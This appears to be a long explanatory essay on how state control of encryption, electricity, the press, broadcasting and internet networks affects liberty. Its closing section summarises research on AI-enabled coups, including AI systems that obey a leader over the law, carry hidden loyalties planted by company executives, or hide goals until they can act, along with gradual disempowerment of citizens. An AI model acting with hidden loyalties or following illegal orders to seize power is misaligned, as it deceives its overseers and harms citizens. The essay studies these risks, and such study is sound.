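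The United States classed encryption software as a munition, so anyone who wanted to export it needed an arms licence. In the 1990s officials readily approved only weak products, usually with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and in 1995 a French researcher took eight days to find one by trying possible keys on about 120 workstations and two larger computers. Each extra bit doubles the work. A machine that could try every 40-bit key in an hour would need more than a trillion times the age of the universe to try every 128-bit key. The export rules therefore largely determined whether a foreign government or a thief could read a customer's messages.

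Americans could legally use strong encryption at home, but the export rules affected them too. Companies disliked making separate domestic and foreign versions, and nobody could easily post a program on the internet for Americans only. Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991, and it soon spread abroad. Federal investigators pursued him for three years before dropping the case in 1996 without charges. Meanwhile, MIT Press published the program's source code as a book, which people could legally export.

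In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would have encrypted phone calls while leaving the government able to decrypt them. Each chip had its own key, and two government agencies would each hold half of it. Police with legal authorisation could obtain both halves and decrypt the call. The chip would have protected people from eavesdropping neighbours and foreign spies, but they would have had to trust officials to use the keys only when the law allowed. In a 1994 *Time*/CNN poll, 80% of Americans opposed the plan. That year Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could forge the data police needed to decrypt calls and still use the chip's encryption. The scheme was voluntary, and few people bought phones with the chip.

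The main legal challenge came from Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley. He had written an encryption program, and the State Department told him he needed an arms licence to publish it. In *Bernstein v. United States*, a federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code is speech, so requiring a licence to publish it was unconstitutional, and a panel of appeals judges agreed in 1999. The full appeals court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules in January 2000, before the court could decide. Companies could then export consumer products with encryption keys of any length after a review, and programmers could post source code after notifying the government.

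The change helped people whom no court had mentioned. Strong encryption now protects online banking, medical records and journalists' sources, and WhatsApp switched it on by default for about a billion users in 2016. People have more effective freedom because they can do business and talk privately across borders. They also depend less on officials choosing not to read their messages, because encryption can prevent it.

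Police and intelligence agencies say that encryption seriously hampers their work. FBI directors have warned since 2014 that investigators with a valid warrant increasingly cannot read the messages of terrorists, drug traffickers and people who abuse children. They have a point, because encryption protects criminals as well as it protects anybody else. How much it hampers investigations is less certain. The FBI used to say that it could not open about 7,800 phones in a single year, but admitted in 2018 that it had counted many of them more than once. *The Washington Post* put the true number at between 1,000 and 2,000. Police can also get messages in other ways. In 2020 French and Dutch police broke into EncroChat, an encrypted phone network popular with criminals, and the operation led to thousands of arrests.

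Weakening encryption for the police weakens it for everyone. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites and browsers into using the weak keys that the old export rules had required. In 2024 Chinese hackers broke into American telephone companies and reached systems used for court-ordered wiretaps. US officials then advised people to use encrypted apps.

The government kept trying to read private messages after the relaxation. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed the National Security Agency spending about $250 million a year on a programme that included secretly weakening commercial encryption. Users of the weakened products did not know about this, so they could not challenge it as Bernstein had challenged the licensing rules.

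### Electricity and the Tennessee Valley

With electricity, the American government mostly supplied a technology that private companies had been slow to provide. *Short- and Long-Run Impacts of Rural Electrification* (Lewis and Severnini, 2017) reports that by 1930, 85% of non-farm households had electricity but fewer than 10% of farms did. A mile of line might serve 50 to 200 customers in a city but only three in a rural area, so companies expected to lose money on rural lines. The federal government set up the Tennessee Valley Authority in 1933 to build dams and sell their power, and in 1935 the Rural Electrification Administration began making low-interest loans for rural lines. By 1955 it had financed more than 1.4 million miles of them.

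Lewis and Severnini used the openings of large power plants to estimate what electricity was worth to farmers. The plants mainly served cities, so their locations had little to do with farmers' needs, but farms near a new plant were more likely to get a connection. The study compared changes in 2,162 rural counties as the distance to the nearest plant fell, adjusting for differences between states and for each county's starting conditions. Where a new plant shortened that distance, land and house prices rose but local incomes hardly changed.

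The two economists calculated from the land prices that a typical farm household would have given up 24% of its annual income for electricity, about $2,400 a year in 1990 dollars. About 60% of the benefit came from better homes. Washing machines saved roughly nine hours a week, and pumped water spared a typical household a mile of walking every day. A study of incomes alone would have missed most of these gains, which is Sen's reason for looking at what people can do.

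Judging by these numbers, the companies' caution was also a bad guide to the value of rural lines. At three farms a mile, each mile of line brought benefits of 3 × $2,400 = $7,200 a year. A mile cost $13,500 to $16,000 in the early 1930s, so the benefits would have matched the cost in about two years. Under the government's programme, the cost soon fell below one year's benefits. But a company could collect only what farmers paid in bills, not the full value of an easier life.

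In 2000, decades after everyone was connected, counties that got electricity early still had 15% more people than similar counties that got it late. This does not show that public ownership was necessary, because many of the power plants in the study were private, and leaving out the TVA's counties did not change the main results. Kitchens, another economist, found that households in counties with TVA contracts paid about the same for power as households elsewhere. The studies show that getting power to farms was very valuable, and history shows that government lending sped it up.

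An electricity connection also frees people only if they can afford to use it. American farmers could get federal loans for wiring and appliances. *Adoption of Electricity in Rural Rwanda 10 Years after Connection* (Masselus, Ankel-Peters and colleagues) found that nearly half of households in Rwandan communities with a grid still had no connection, and that connected households used little power.

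Kline and Moretti (2013), in *Local Economic Development, Agglomeration Economies, and the Big Push*, examined the whole TVA, including its roads and its 650-mile shipping canal. The region was one of the poorest in the country, so a simple comparison with other places would have been unfair. Kline and Moretti compared it with 828 counties in six similar authorities that Congress had considered but never approved, as well as with the rest of the South and the rest of the country. They adjusted for 38 characteristics measured before the dams were built. As a check, they applied the same method to changes between 1900 and 1940, before most of the money arrived, and found no significant difference.

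Between 1940 and 2000, manufacturing employment grew 5 to 6 percentage points more per decade in the TVA region than in comparison counties. Farm jobs increased while the region received federal money, then fell back after Congress made the TVA's power system pay for itself in 1959, but factory jobs kept growing. Manufacturing wages barely changed, but family incomes probably rose as people moved from farms to better-paid factory work.

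Some of this growth came at other regions' expense. Factories make one another more productive when they cluster, and Kline and Moretti estimated that the TVA region's gains from clustering were offset by equal losses elsewhere. But the dams and roads also directly raised productivity in American manufacturing as a whole by about 0.3%. Over the long run, the programme's benefits were worth $23.8 billion and its costs $17.3 billion. These results are good evidence against Jane Jacobs's 1984 essay "Why TVA Failed".

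### The families under the reservoirs

That accounting leaves out how the TVA got its land. Its dams displaced more than 15,000 families, nearly 3,000 of them for its first, Norris Dam in Tennessee. The TVA offered each owner a price and refused to bargain. If the owner said no, the TVA could take the land by court order, and three commissioners, not a jury, set the compensation. Tenant farmers owned no land, so they received nothing for it. The TVA also barred Black families from living in Norris, the model town it built beside the dam.

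The courts gave landowners little help. After Fontana Dam flooded the only good road to some mountain land in North Carolina, the TVA tried to take the land as well. Lower courts ruled that the TVA did not need it for the dam, but in 1946 the Supreme Court held that this was not for judges to decide. The federal government had also promised the county a new road but never finished it, and in 2010 agreed to pay the county $52 million instead.

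Judged by effective freedom, the TVA probably made far more people freer than it made less free, since millions gained electricity, flood protection or better jobs. Judged by non-interference, the displaced families suffered a severe loss that other people's gains did not cancel. They were also dominated, because an agency with a duty to develop the whole valley could take their homes on its own terms and no court would question its reasons. A private power company with the right to take land could have treated them just as badly. Either owner would have called for much the same remedies, including a jury to set the price, help for tenants and a judge who could ask whether the land was necessary.

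The TVA's customers were in a better position because it sold most of its power to city utilities and cooperatives, whose managers answered to local voters or members. But in 1939 it bought out the main private electricity company in Tennessee and went from being a competitor to being the only supplier for most of the state. Local control also did not always protect customers, since the city utility that lost the Memphis disconnection case was selling TVA power.

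### What separates the three cases

Orwell's test does not explain all of this. A hydroelectric dam is as expensive and centralised as a battleship, yet the TVA's electricity freed far more people than it subjugated. Cost determines who can own a technology. To predict how public control will affect liberty, we also need to know whether other people can copy the technology, whether sharing it endangers others, and whether the government is restricting or supplying it.

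| Technology | Can others copy it? | Does sharing it endanger others? | What the US government did | Effect on liberty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fissionable material | Only with huge plants | Yes, gravely | Owned it and lent out small amounts | Small loss for most people, probable gain in safety |
| Bomb designs | Yes, once published | Somewhat, since a builder still needs the material | Made them secret from creation | Loss for the press and for scientists, uncertain gain in safety |
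| Encryption | Yes, at almost no cost | Indirectly, by hiding crimes | Restricted exports until 2000 | Loss of privacy, then a large gain after control loosened |
| Electricity | Power lines are costly to duplicate | Very little | Built dams and paid for rural lines | Large gain for customers, severe loss for displaced families |

Restriction is easiest to justify when a technology is dangerous to share and hard to copy. A ban on private plutonium affects almost nobody's plans, and the government can enforce it because the plants are too big to hide. If a technology is dangerous but easy to copy, the government can enforce a restriction only by controlling what people say and write. In 1979 it got a court order to stop *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, but dropped the case six months later after a newspaper published similar information. If the technology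 is also mainly protective, as encryption is, a ban makes the people who obey it less safe, while determined criminals get a copy elsewhere.

Government threatens liberty less when it supplies a technology than when it restricts one, but supplying it can still threaten liberty. The Soviet Union also electrified its countryside through a state monopoly, and its citizens got light without gaining any power over the officials who controlled it. Government supply was less dangerous in the United States because people could vote, sue and read critical newspapers. The TVA did its worst harm when it took from some people to supply others.

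Three cases from one country cannot prove a general rule, and other differences between them may matter too. Comparisons within each case are more reliable. American courts, newspapers and elections were much the same for plutonium as for bomb designs, and for encryption in 1999 as in 2001, but citizens' freedom varied with the kind of control.

AI does not fit neatly into any row of the table. In 2022, Stanley thought ChatGPT looked like one of Orwell's tanks, because only a few giant companies could build such a system. By 2025 he saw some hope that AI would turn out more like a musket, since more developers could train good models and people could run smaller ones on their own computers. Training a frontier model takes a plant as conspicuous as a uranium factory, but the finished model is a file, and anyone who obtains it can copy it. People who want AI run like the TVA and people who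 want it run like the AEC disagree mainly about how dangerous that copy would be in the wrong hands.

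## What happened where governments owned the press, broadcasting and the internet?

Owning a newspaper gives a minister more power over its editor than controlling the electricity network does, because the minister can appoint the editor instead of having to threaten them. Citizens need newspapers, broadcasters and the internet to find out what their government is doing and to organise against it. Public ownership of them therefore affects the checks that make other kinds of public control safer.

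Economists have two rival theories of what government ownership of the media does. According to the public interest theory, it corrects market failures. News costs a lot to gather and very little to pass on, and people can easily learn it without paying, so private firms may supply too little. Private owners may also slant what they publish in favour of the rich. The managers of the British Broadcasting Corporation (BBC) used arguments like these to defend its monopoly, which lasted until 1955 in television and 1973 in radio.

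According to the public choice theory, politicians use the media they own to stay in power. They hide their failures and leave voters with no other account to compare with the official one, while competing private owners give people several to choose from. If this theory is right, the governments with the fewest checks on them should own the most media, whereas under the public interest theory the governments that serve their citizens best should own more, and their citizens should be freer as a result.

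### Ninety-seven countries in 1999

In *Who Owns the Media?* (2003), Djankov, McLiesh and colleagues tested these predictions in 97 countries. They traced the chain of shareholders behind each country's five largest daily newspapers and five largest television stations with local news to find who ultimately controlled each one. On average, states owned 29% of the press and 64% of television, weighted by audience. Families owned most of the rest.

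Autocratic governments owned far more of the media than democratic ones did. Among countries with similar incomes, schooling and state ownership of other industries, the state's share of the press was about 67 percentage points higher under the most autocratic governments than under the least autocratic, and its share of television was about 58 points higher. This fits the public choice theory and is hard to reconcile with the other theory.

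Djankov and colleagues then compared how free people were in countries with more and less state ownership of the media. They adjusted for income per person, the extent of state ownership in the whole economy, primary school enrolment and how autocratic the government was, since these might otherwise explain the differences. The table gives the estimated difference in each outcome between a country whose state owns none of the leading outlets and one whose state owns all of them. Every outcome runs from 0 to 1.

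| Outcome | State owns the press | State owns television |
|---|---|---|
| Journalists jailed, 1997–99 | 0.45 higher | 0.41 higher |
| Internet freedom | 0.42 lower | 0.13 lower, may be chance |
| Political rights | 0.18 lower | 0.12 lower, borderline |
| Civil liberties | 0.15 lower | 0.07 lower, may be chance |

The difference in political rights is about one point on the seven-point scale of Freedom House, the American organisation that compiled the ratings. The results for the press barely changed when Djankov and colleagues left out the rich countries.

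The "internet freedom" measure only records whether the state had a monopoly on internet access, so that row mostly shows that governments which own newspapers tend to own networks too. The count of jailed journalists can make a repressive country look free, because a government that already controls every newsroom has no independent journalists to arrest. Six of the 17 autocracies jailed journalists, compared with 11 of the 28 countries between autocracy and democracy. A second count, from another organisation, showed no clear link with ownership.

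State ownership of television had a weaker link with freedom than state ownership of the press. Djankov and colleagues suggest that private newspapers keep a check on state television, and they found worse outcomes where the state owned both. Only five of the 97 governments owned a larger share of the leading newspapers than of the television stations, so a state that owned the press usually owned television too, and its citizens had few other places to get news.

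Western Europe's governments owned 55% of television by audience and none of the leading newspapers, and its citizens were among the freest in the world. The Swiss state's share of television was 89%, not far below the Russian state's 96%. Peru and Turkey had no state-owned outlets among their top five newspapers or top five television stations, yet both jailed journalists.

Djankov and colleagues do not claim that state ownership caused the differences they found, since something they did not measure might explain both the ownership and the differences. In their data, people in countries with a fully state-owned press lived almost ten years less than people in similar countries with a private one. Sen's work on famine suggests that a free press saves lives, but ten years is too large a gap to attribute to newspaper ownership. These countries probably had other problems that the four adjustments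 missed, and those problems may also account for part of the gap in political rights. But if a state-owned press helps autocrats stay in power, adjusting for autocracy hides some of the harm that state ownership does.

Djankov and colleagues found no benefit from state ownership in life expectancy, infant deaths, nutrition or sanitation, which counts against one defence of it. Lenin asked whom the free press was for, and his followers argued that state newspapers would serve the poor, whom private owners ignored. If they had, citizens might have gained effective freedom even as they lost civil liberties.

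### What keeps a public broadcaster independent

The study classes both the BBC and a Myanmar station run directly by the Ministry of Information and Culture as state-owned. In Myanmar, officials could decide what went on air and dismiss anyone who objected. In Britain, the prime minister in practice chose the BBC's governors, but the BBC's charter limited ministers' control over its programmes. State ownership alone therefore cannot explain why state television is compatible with freedom in one country and not in another.

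The BBC's early history shows that a government can influence a broadcaster without giving it orders. During the general strike of 1926, when the BBC was still a private company with a government licence, some ministers wanted to commandeer it, but the cabinet decided not to. The BBC's head, John Reith, wrote in his diary that ministers "know that they can trust us not to be really impartial", and the Labour leader, Ramsay MacDonald, did not get on the air. In Pettit's terms, the government dominated the BBC without interfering. It did so before it owned the BBC, which became a public corporation the following year.

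In *Explaining the De Facto Independence of Public Broadcasters* (2010), the political scientist Chris Hanretty compared 36 broadcasters. He judged political control by how often their chief executives lost their jobs soon after a change of government. By this measure, broadcasters with stronger legal protection were more independent. The measure is imperfect, since a chief executive may also keep the job by pleasing each government in turn. Independence may also partly explain the legal protection, because politicians who already respect a broadcaster's independence are more willing to write it into law.

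Germany has some of the strongest protection against government control of public broadcasting. After the Nazis used radio for propaganda, the Allies and the new German states set up broadcasters that the central government did not control. In 1961 the Constitutional Court stopped Chancellor Konrad Adenauer's government from launching a government television company. In 2009 politicians on the board of the public broadcaster ZDF refused to renew the contract of its editor-in-chief, and in 2014 the court limited politicians and other representatives of the state to a third of the seats on ZDF's supervisory bodies. In 2021 it overruled the state of Saxony-Anhalt, which had blocked an increase in the fee that pays for public broadcasting.

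In Poland, an ordinary statute protected the independence of public broadcasting, and a parliamentary majority could change it. At the end of 2015, a new government passed a law that let the treasury minister appoint and dismiss the heads of public television and radio, and their news soon favoured the ruling party. That party lost power in 2023. Within days of taking office, the next government dismissed the broadcasters' managers and took the public news channel off the air, without waiting for a new law that the president would probably have vetoed. Many lawyers who had criticised the first takeover doubted that the second was legal. In Hungary, where one party held a two-thirds majority and could rewrite the constitution, the opposition's candidate for prime minister got five minutes on public television in the 2022 campaign.

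Governments can influence broadcasters through funding as effectively as through appointments. The US Congress used to approve funds for public broadcasting two years in advance, so that politicians could not punish a station for its current programmes. In July 2025, at the request of President Trump, who accused the broadcasters of bias, Congress cancelled $1.1 billion it had already approved. The corporation that distributed the money then closed down. The government did not take over any station, and American public broadcasting was never large enough for the cuts to leave viewers without news. But any broadcaster with a yearly or revocable budget could conclude that it risks losing its funding if its programmes displease politicians.

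These few countries were chosen for their contrasts, so comparing them cannot establish how much each safeguard contributes. The comparison does suggest that legal protection lasts longest when a governing party cannot repeal it alone. It also fits Acemoglu and Robinson's view that rules depend on people willing to defend them, since the orders of Germany's court took effect only because governments obeyed them.

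### Internet shutdowns at African elections

A government can control what people learn from the internet by cutting the connection, even if it runs no online news service. Most households and phones connect through an internet service provider, a company that carries their traffic, so a government that wants a blackout needs the providers to cooperate. In *Blocking the Bottleneck*, Freyburg and Garbe (2018) asked whether a blackout is easier to impose when the state owns one of the providers.

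The study covered all 33 national elections held in 2014–2016 in the sub-Saharan African countries for which it had ownership data. Ten of these elections had an internet shutdown, defined to include deliberate slowing and the blocking of major platforms such as WhatsApp. The study counted a state as an owner if the state held a majority of at least one provider, because state companies often run the main cables that other providers use.

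The study uses qualitative comparative analysis, in which researchers code each case as having or lacking a few conditions, here state ownership, autocracy and violence by people outside the government. They then use logic to remove the conditions that make no difference, leaving the shortest combinations that always occur with a shutdown or always occur without one.

Shutdowns happened in all six elections where an autocracy owned a provider, whether or not the election was violent, and in all four violent elections where the state owned no provider. No shutdown happened in the 14 elections where a democracy owned a provider, or in the nine peaceful elections where the state owned none.

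Sorting the same elections by regime and ownership gives the following numbers of shutdowns.

| | State owns a provider | State owns no provider |
|---|---|---|
| **Autocracy** | 6 of 6 elections | 3 of 5 elections |
| **Democracy** | 0 of 14 elections | 1 of 8 elections |

The type of government mattered much more than ownership. Internet shutdowns accompanied nine of the 11 elections in autocracies and only one of the 22 in democracies. The one in a democracy was in Gabon in 2016, but Freyburg and Garbe note that two widely used ratings class Gabon as an autocracy, which would put all ten shutdowns in autocracies.

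The evidence that ownership matters among autocracies rests on 11 elections. Shutdowns occurred in all six where the state owned an internet provider and in three of the five where it did not. The two exceptions were the Central African Republic and Mauritania. If ownership were irrelevant and those two elections fell at random among the 11, both would land in the group of five 18% of the time (10 of 55 arrangements). The coding is also uncertain. Ethiopia and Equatorial Guinea, which both owned a provider, disrupted the internet so often that Freyburg and Garbe found it hard to tell whether the elections were the reason, but they counted both as shutdowns. Without those two shutdowns, the figures would be four of six and three of five, which are nearly the same proportion.

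The 14 elections without a shutdown in democracies that owned a provider are also less reassuring now, because three of those countries later restricted the internet during or after an election. Benin cut off the internet on election day in 2019. Zambia blocked WhatsApp and other platforms during its 2021 election, until a court ordered the regulator to restore them. Tanzania imposed a five-day national blackout after its October 2025 election while the security forces killed protesters, according to Rosson and Anthonio's *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance* (2026).

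### Control without ownership

Private providers also shut down on government orders. In the Republic of Congo in 2016, all three providers were private, and all three shut down on the interior minister's orders. One belonged to a large Indian company, one to a large South African company, and one to a Congolese businessman whose family was reportedly close to the president. Uganda had eight providers that year, and the largest blocked social media on polling day, but Vodafone Uganda, whose main owners were British and Dutch, stayed connected.

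Freyburg and Garbe suspect that companies based in democracies risk more at home by helping a dictator, while companies expanding in poorer markets cannot risk angering the governments there. One firm in one election is very weak evidence for this, and governments can usually withdraw the licence of a company that refuses. But a customer in Uganda whose provider refused the order was better off than she would have been if the country had only one network, whoever owned it.

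Nominally private companies may also belong to the ruler's circle. *Telecommunications Ownership and Control (TOSCO)*, by Freyburg, Garbe and Wavre, traces the shareholders of African providers from 2000 to 2016. In Angola in 2016, the state oil company held a quarter of Unitel, the largest provider, and the president's daughter held at least a quarter. Most of Movicel, another provider, belonged to firms controlled by members of the president's entourage, among them the telecommunications minister and officers of the presidential guard. Movicel was legally private, but listing it that way is misleading about who could switch it off.

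The dataset also shows that African governments sold much of what they had owned, mostly to foreign companies. By 2016, 58% of the providers had headquarters abroad, up from 42% in 2000. Freyburg and colleagues found no clear link between how democratic a country was and how much of the sector its government owned, though providers owned by individuals or families were more common under autocrats. Fewer people were online where the state owned more of the companies. That is some evidence against the public interest theory, which holds that states connect the customers whom private firms neglect, but this simple correlation could also be due to weak economies or rulers who feared the internet. *The political power of internet business* (2023), the published version of this work, extends the data to 2019 for 49 countries.

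State ownership may matter more in the transit networks that link a country's access networks to the rest of the world than in the access networks themselves, which connect people's homes and phones. A state monopoly on access is no sign of autocracy, since democratic Uruguay has one and so does Cuba. But in *Network Topology Facilitates Internet Traffic Control in Autocracies*, which covers 75 countries, Keremoğlu, Weidmann and colleagues (2024) found that state-owned carriers had far more influence over transit than private ones in autocracies, and no such advantage in democracies.

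Transit makes censorship easier because one carrier may serve many access networks, so officials can watch or block traffic at a single point. Households cannot switch away from the carrier because they have no contract with it. In the earlier example of five electricity suppliers, transit corresponds to the single set of wires they all use. The study measures how much traffic a state could interfere with and does not show that it did.

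*Destination Unreachable* (Bischof, Pitcher and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to measuring how governments use their control. It compares 219 national shutdowns with 714 accidental outages between January 2018 and August 2021. Countries where the state controlled more of the country's internet addresses had more shutdowns but not more accidents. If state companies in poor autocracies simply ran worse networks, accidents would have been more common too. Shutdowns, unlike accidents, were also many times more likely on days of elections, protests and coups.

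This is better evidence than the African elections alone that state ownership and deliberate shutdowns go together. But it covers only national blackouts and leaves out India, which had more than twice as many shutdowns as any other country between 2019 and 2025, according to the Internet Society's *Shutdown Trends from 2019 to 2025* (2026). Almost all of India's shutdowns affected particular districts.

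India has competitive elections, and most Indians use private networks, chiefly Reliance Jio and Bharti Airtel. Officials can shut down the internet without owning these companies because the law lets them order a suspension. The Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that the government must publish such orders and may not suspend the internet indefinitely, but Rosson and Anthonio counted 65 shutdowns in India in 2025, out of 313 worldwide. A district that loses its internet has too few voters to bring down a government, and the rest of the country stays online.

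An Indian shopkeeper whose private provider must obey such orders is exposed to officials in much the same way as one who uses a state network, if freedom is judged by the standard of non-domination. But more people have to comply when the networks are private. A government that owns the network can replace a manager who refuses, while one that relies on private companies needs legal power over all of them, or enough influence to do without it.

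### Does ownership itself do the harm?

Rulers who face few checks are more likely both to censor and to own the media. Comparing countries, as most of this evidence does, therefore cannot easily show whether a ruler would have done less harm without control of the newspapers or the network. A better test compares people who live under the same ruler but can watch different things.

In 1999, NTV was the only national television channel in Russia independent of the government, and its signal reached about three-quarters of the population. Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya, in *Media and Political Persuasion* (2011), compared that year's parliamentary election results in otherwise similar places that did and didn't receive NTV. They estimated that the channel cut the government party's vote by 8.9 percentage points and raised that of the main opposition parties by 6.3. In 2001 the state-controlled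 gas company Gazprom took over NTV. The study measured the effect of an independent channel, not of its takeover, but it gives a good idea of what the government stood to gain from controlling it.

Ukraine's presidential election in the same year shows that NTV's independence mattered more than its private ownership. International monitors found that the state channel UT1 gave 51% of its first-round election coverage to the incumbent, and that three-quarters of this was favourable. Inter, a private channel whose owners included a deputy speaker of parliament, gave him 48.5%, of which 73% was favourable. STB, another private channel, gave him 23%, of which 40% was favourable. Djankov and colleagues, who report these figures, classed both Inter and STB as private, so their study probably understates how much of the media governments controlled.

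For internet providers, the equivalent test would compare companies with different owners that receive the same order from the same government. The Elite Networks Project is matching the African ownership data with records of people's use of virtual private networks, which disguise where a user's traffic is going, to identify which providers blocked access between 2017 and 2021. Until such results exist, the evidence that state ownership makes shutdowns more likely comes mainly from comparing countries. There is much stronger evidence that unchecked rulers order shutdowns, whether the providers are state-owned or private.

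Peru under President Alberto Fujimori shows that private ownership can do little to protect people, but that having many owners still helps. His intelligence chief, Vladimiro Montesinos, bribed judges, politicians and the owners of television channels, and kept careful records. McMillan and Zoido, in *How to Subvert Democracy* (2004), found that he typically paid a channel's owner about a hundred times as much as a politician. Any one channel could expose him, so he needed nearly all of them, and each owner could demand a high price. A government that owned the channels would not have had to pay anyone. In September 2000 Canal N, a small cable channel he had not bribed, broadcast a video of him bribing a congressman, and by the end of November Fujimori was out of office.

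## Would advanced AI make governments less dependent on their citizens?

Montesinos had to bribe Peru's television owners because he needed their help to control what viewers saw. Rulers usually need help from many more people. Workers produce the country's income, taxpayers hand over part of it, officials carry out orders and soldiers defend the government. Any of them can refuse or do the job badly, so rulers have had reasons to keep them educated, healthy and reasonably content.

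Charles Tilly, like Hariri and Wingender in their account of muskets, thought that states had become more responsive because they needed their citizens' cooperation. The political scientist Margaret Levi argued in 1988 that governments rely on most people paying their taxes more or less willingly, not on constant coercion. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues build on Tilly and Levi to suggest that the state's need for cooperation may do more than elections to keep governments in line with what people want. They add that this need is hard to notice because nobody has ever seen a state without it.

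People who are needed by their government gain leverage over it only if enough of them can withhold their help at once. The Soviet Union needed its workers and soldiers as much as any democracy did, yet they were not free, and Frederick William got his taxes in Prussia by making concessions to the nobles. AI that could do most human work might remove even the possibility of leverage, because rulers would no longer need people's help. No government has yet replaced its officials, soldiers and taxpayers with AI, so the argument concerns a possible future. The nearest measurements come from countries that depend on oil income and from Chinese local governments that bought facial-recognition systems.

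### Orders that nobody can refuse

If a minister tells the state electricity network to cut off a newspaper editor, employees have to carry out the order. If ten employees are involved and each has an independent 10% chance of refusing or telling a reporter, the probability that the order goes through quietly is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. With a hundred employees, it is about one in 38,000. Real officials' choices are not independent, because frightened people watch what their colleagues do, but a large abuse of power still needs many people willing to take part. If software did all the work, the outcome would depend on how it responded to ministers' instructions.

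Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar apply this reasoning to the seizure of whole states in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research institute that studies AI strategy. They consider AI far beyond what existed in April 2025, when they wrote. It would outperform the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, hacking and political strategy, and could control robots able to replace soldiers. They think heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies are the most likely to attempt such a coup, so taking a company from its owners would not remove the danger.

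One risk factor is an AI workforce that puts a leader's orders above the law. Davidson and his co-authors do not expect AI to behave this way by default, because many people will push for government and military systems to obey the law. But a head of state who formally commands the armed forces has a respectable reason to demand that military robots obey him, and in a war a government might deploy the robots before deciding how they should respond to illegal orders. The law may also be unclear, for example when a president and a court disagree about who has authority.

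AI systems could also have hidden loyalties, appearing to serve the ministry or army that uses them while working for someone else. Davidson and his co-authors think company executives are the most likely source, because an executive could have one generation of AI secretly plant the same loyalty in the next. Researchers have already trained models that hide a goal until they can act on it. In 2025, however, the deception was basic, and an executive would have found it very hard to put a hidden loyalty into a major product without employees noticing.

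Even if no army used AI, a small group could gain a decisive advantage by keeping the most capable systems to itself. Developers have good reasons to withhold dangerous abilities from the public, but a chief executive or a president may be able to demand unrestricted access. Rising costs also reduce the number of developers at the frontier, and a government decision to merge them into one project would reduce it further. Courts, journalists and opposition parties would then have to use weaker systems to resist the group.

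In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an interview with Daniel Filan, Davidson says mature democracies rarely suffer military coups but are less secure against "executive coups". In these, an elected leader removes the checks on his power one by one, as happened in Venezuela. Such leaders need a broad coalition, so they have to justify each step to their supporters, and AI officials would free them from that. Davidson also mentions a military government in Ghana that eventually handed back power because so much of society was unhappy with how it ran the country. He thinks a government with enough capable AI might replace the people who would not cooperate.

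The weakest part of this argument is the transition to automated government. A leader who wanted obedient machines would first need generals, engineers and officials to install them, and those people could still refuse. Davidson and his co-authors answer that governments will automate for ordinary reasons, such as military competition and better services, so nobody may see any particular step as a threat. This is more plausible for a benefits office than for an army, which has its own reasons to fear weapons that might turn on it. But an executive coup might not need the army until late, and Davidson and his co-authors note that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when nobody else intervened.

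### Losing influence without a coup

Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which governments come to depend less on their citizens without anyone planning it. Companies replace workers with AI because their competitors do, and governments automate because it is efficient and because they fear falling behind other states. Each decision may be sensible, and each AI system may do what its operators want. But as citizens pay a smaller share of taxes and fill fewer government jobs, the government has less reason to invest in them and risks less by reducing their rights.

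Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In "relative disempowerment", people may be richer than ever, with less crime and better public services, and they may still vote. But AI systems draft the laws, advise the politicians and carry out policy, so citizens have less and less influence over what happens. In "absolute disempowerment", people struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy because machines outcompete them for land and energy. In the milder outcome, whether people were free would depend on what freedom means, since they could have more effective freedom than any earlier generation while living under a government that could take it away at will.

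The state could replace lost wages by taxing or owning AI and sharing out the proceeds, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that this can give the state economic influence over citizens who have lost their own economic influence over it. A family that depends on the minister for both its electricity and its income is less able to defy him than one that earns a wage elsewhere, unless the law puts the payment beyond his control.

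Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that governments and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in money and can threaten their hold on power. A government that taxes its citizens' earnings gains when it builds schools, roads and honest courts. If it gets most of its revenue from taxing AI companies instead, those investments no longer pay for themselves.

Most rich countries are far from that point. According to Drago and Laine, corporate taxes made up only 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in 2022. Automation may even make governments poorer at first. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) models an economy in which the state taxes income from work more heavily than income from capital, as most states do. In this model, when workers' share of income falls, revenue falls relative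 to the economy unless the government changes tax rates.

For example, if income is 100, of which workers earn 60, and the tax rates are 30% on labour and 20% on capital, the government collects 18 + 8 = 26. If workers' share drops to 40, it collects 12 + 12 = 24, and the economy would have to grow by more than 8% to bring revenue back to 26. The government then has less money and also depends less on its workers, because the share of revenue that comes from capital has risen from under a third to a half.

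*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) lists ways that American politicians and executives have proposed to fill such a gap. The investor Mark Cuban suggested a federal charge on each token, the unit of text that AI companies bill for. Gabriel Weinberg of the search company DuckDuckGo proposed a 10% surcharge held for displaced workers, and Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has raised the idea of a 3% levy on revenue from the use of models. Any of these would help pay for public services, but a government that came to rely on them would have a growing interest in the AI companies' success.

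Workers' share of income can also fall without making them poorer. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that in twelve industrialised economies their share is above the level that would maximise wages, so technology that lowered it would raise wages. That result assumes competitive markets, and wages are a poor measure of political influence. The paper also warns of dangers to democratic governments if workers own little of the capital.

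### How far the comparison with oil holds

The phrase "intelligence curse" comes from the "resource curse", the idea that countries rich in oil or minerals tend to be poorer, more corrupt and less democratic than their resource wealth would suggest. A government that sells oil can do without its people's taxes and can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. Smith and Waldner's *Rethinking the Resource Curse* notes that there are many hundreds of books and articles on the subject.

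The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged the link between oil and autocracy in 2011. They followed individual countries over long periods, in some cases from the nineteenth century, and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals had not made them more autocratic. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that the harm began only after the 1970s, when governments in developing countries took over oil income that foreign companies had previously kept. If Andersen and Ross are right, oil became a danger to democracy once the state received the money, and government ownership of AI could carry a similar risk.

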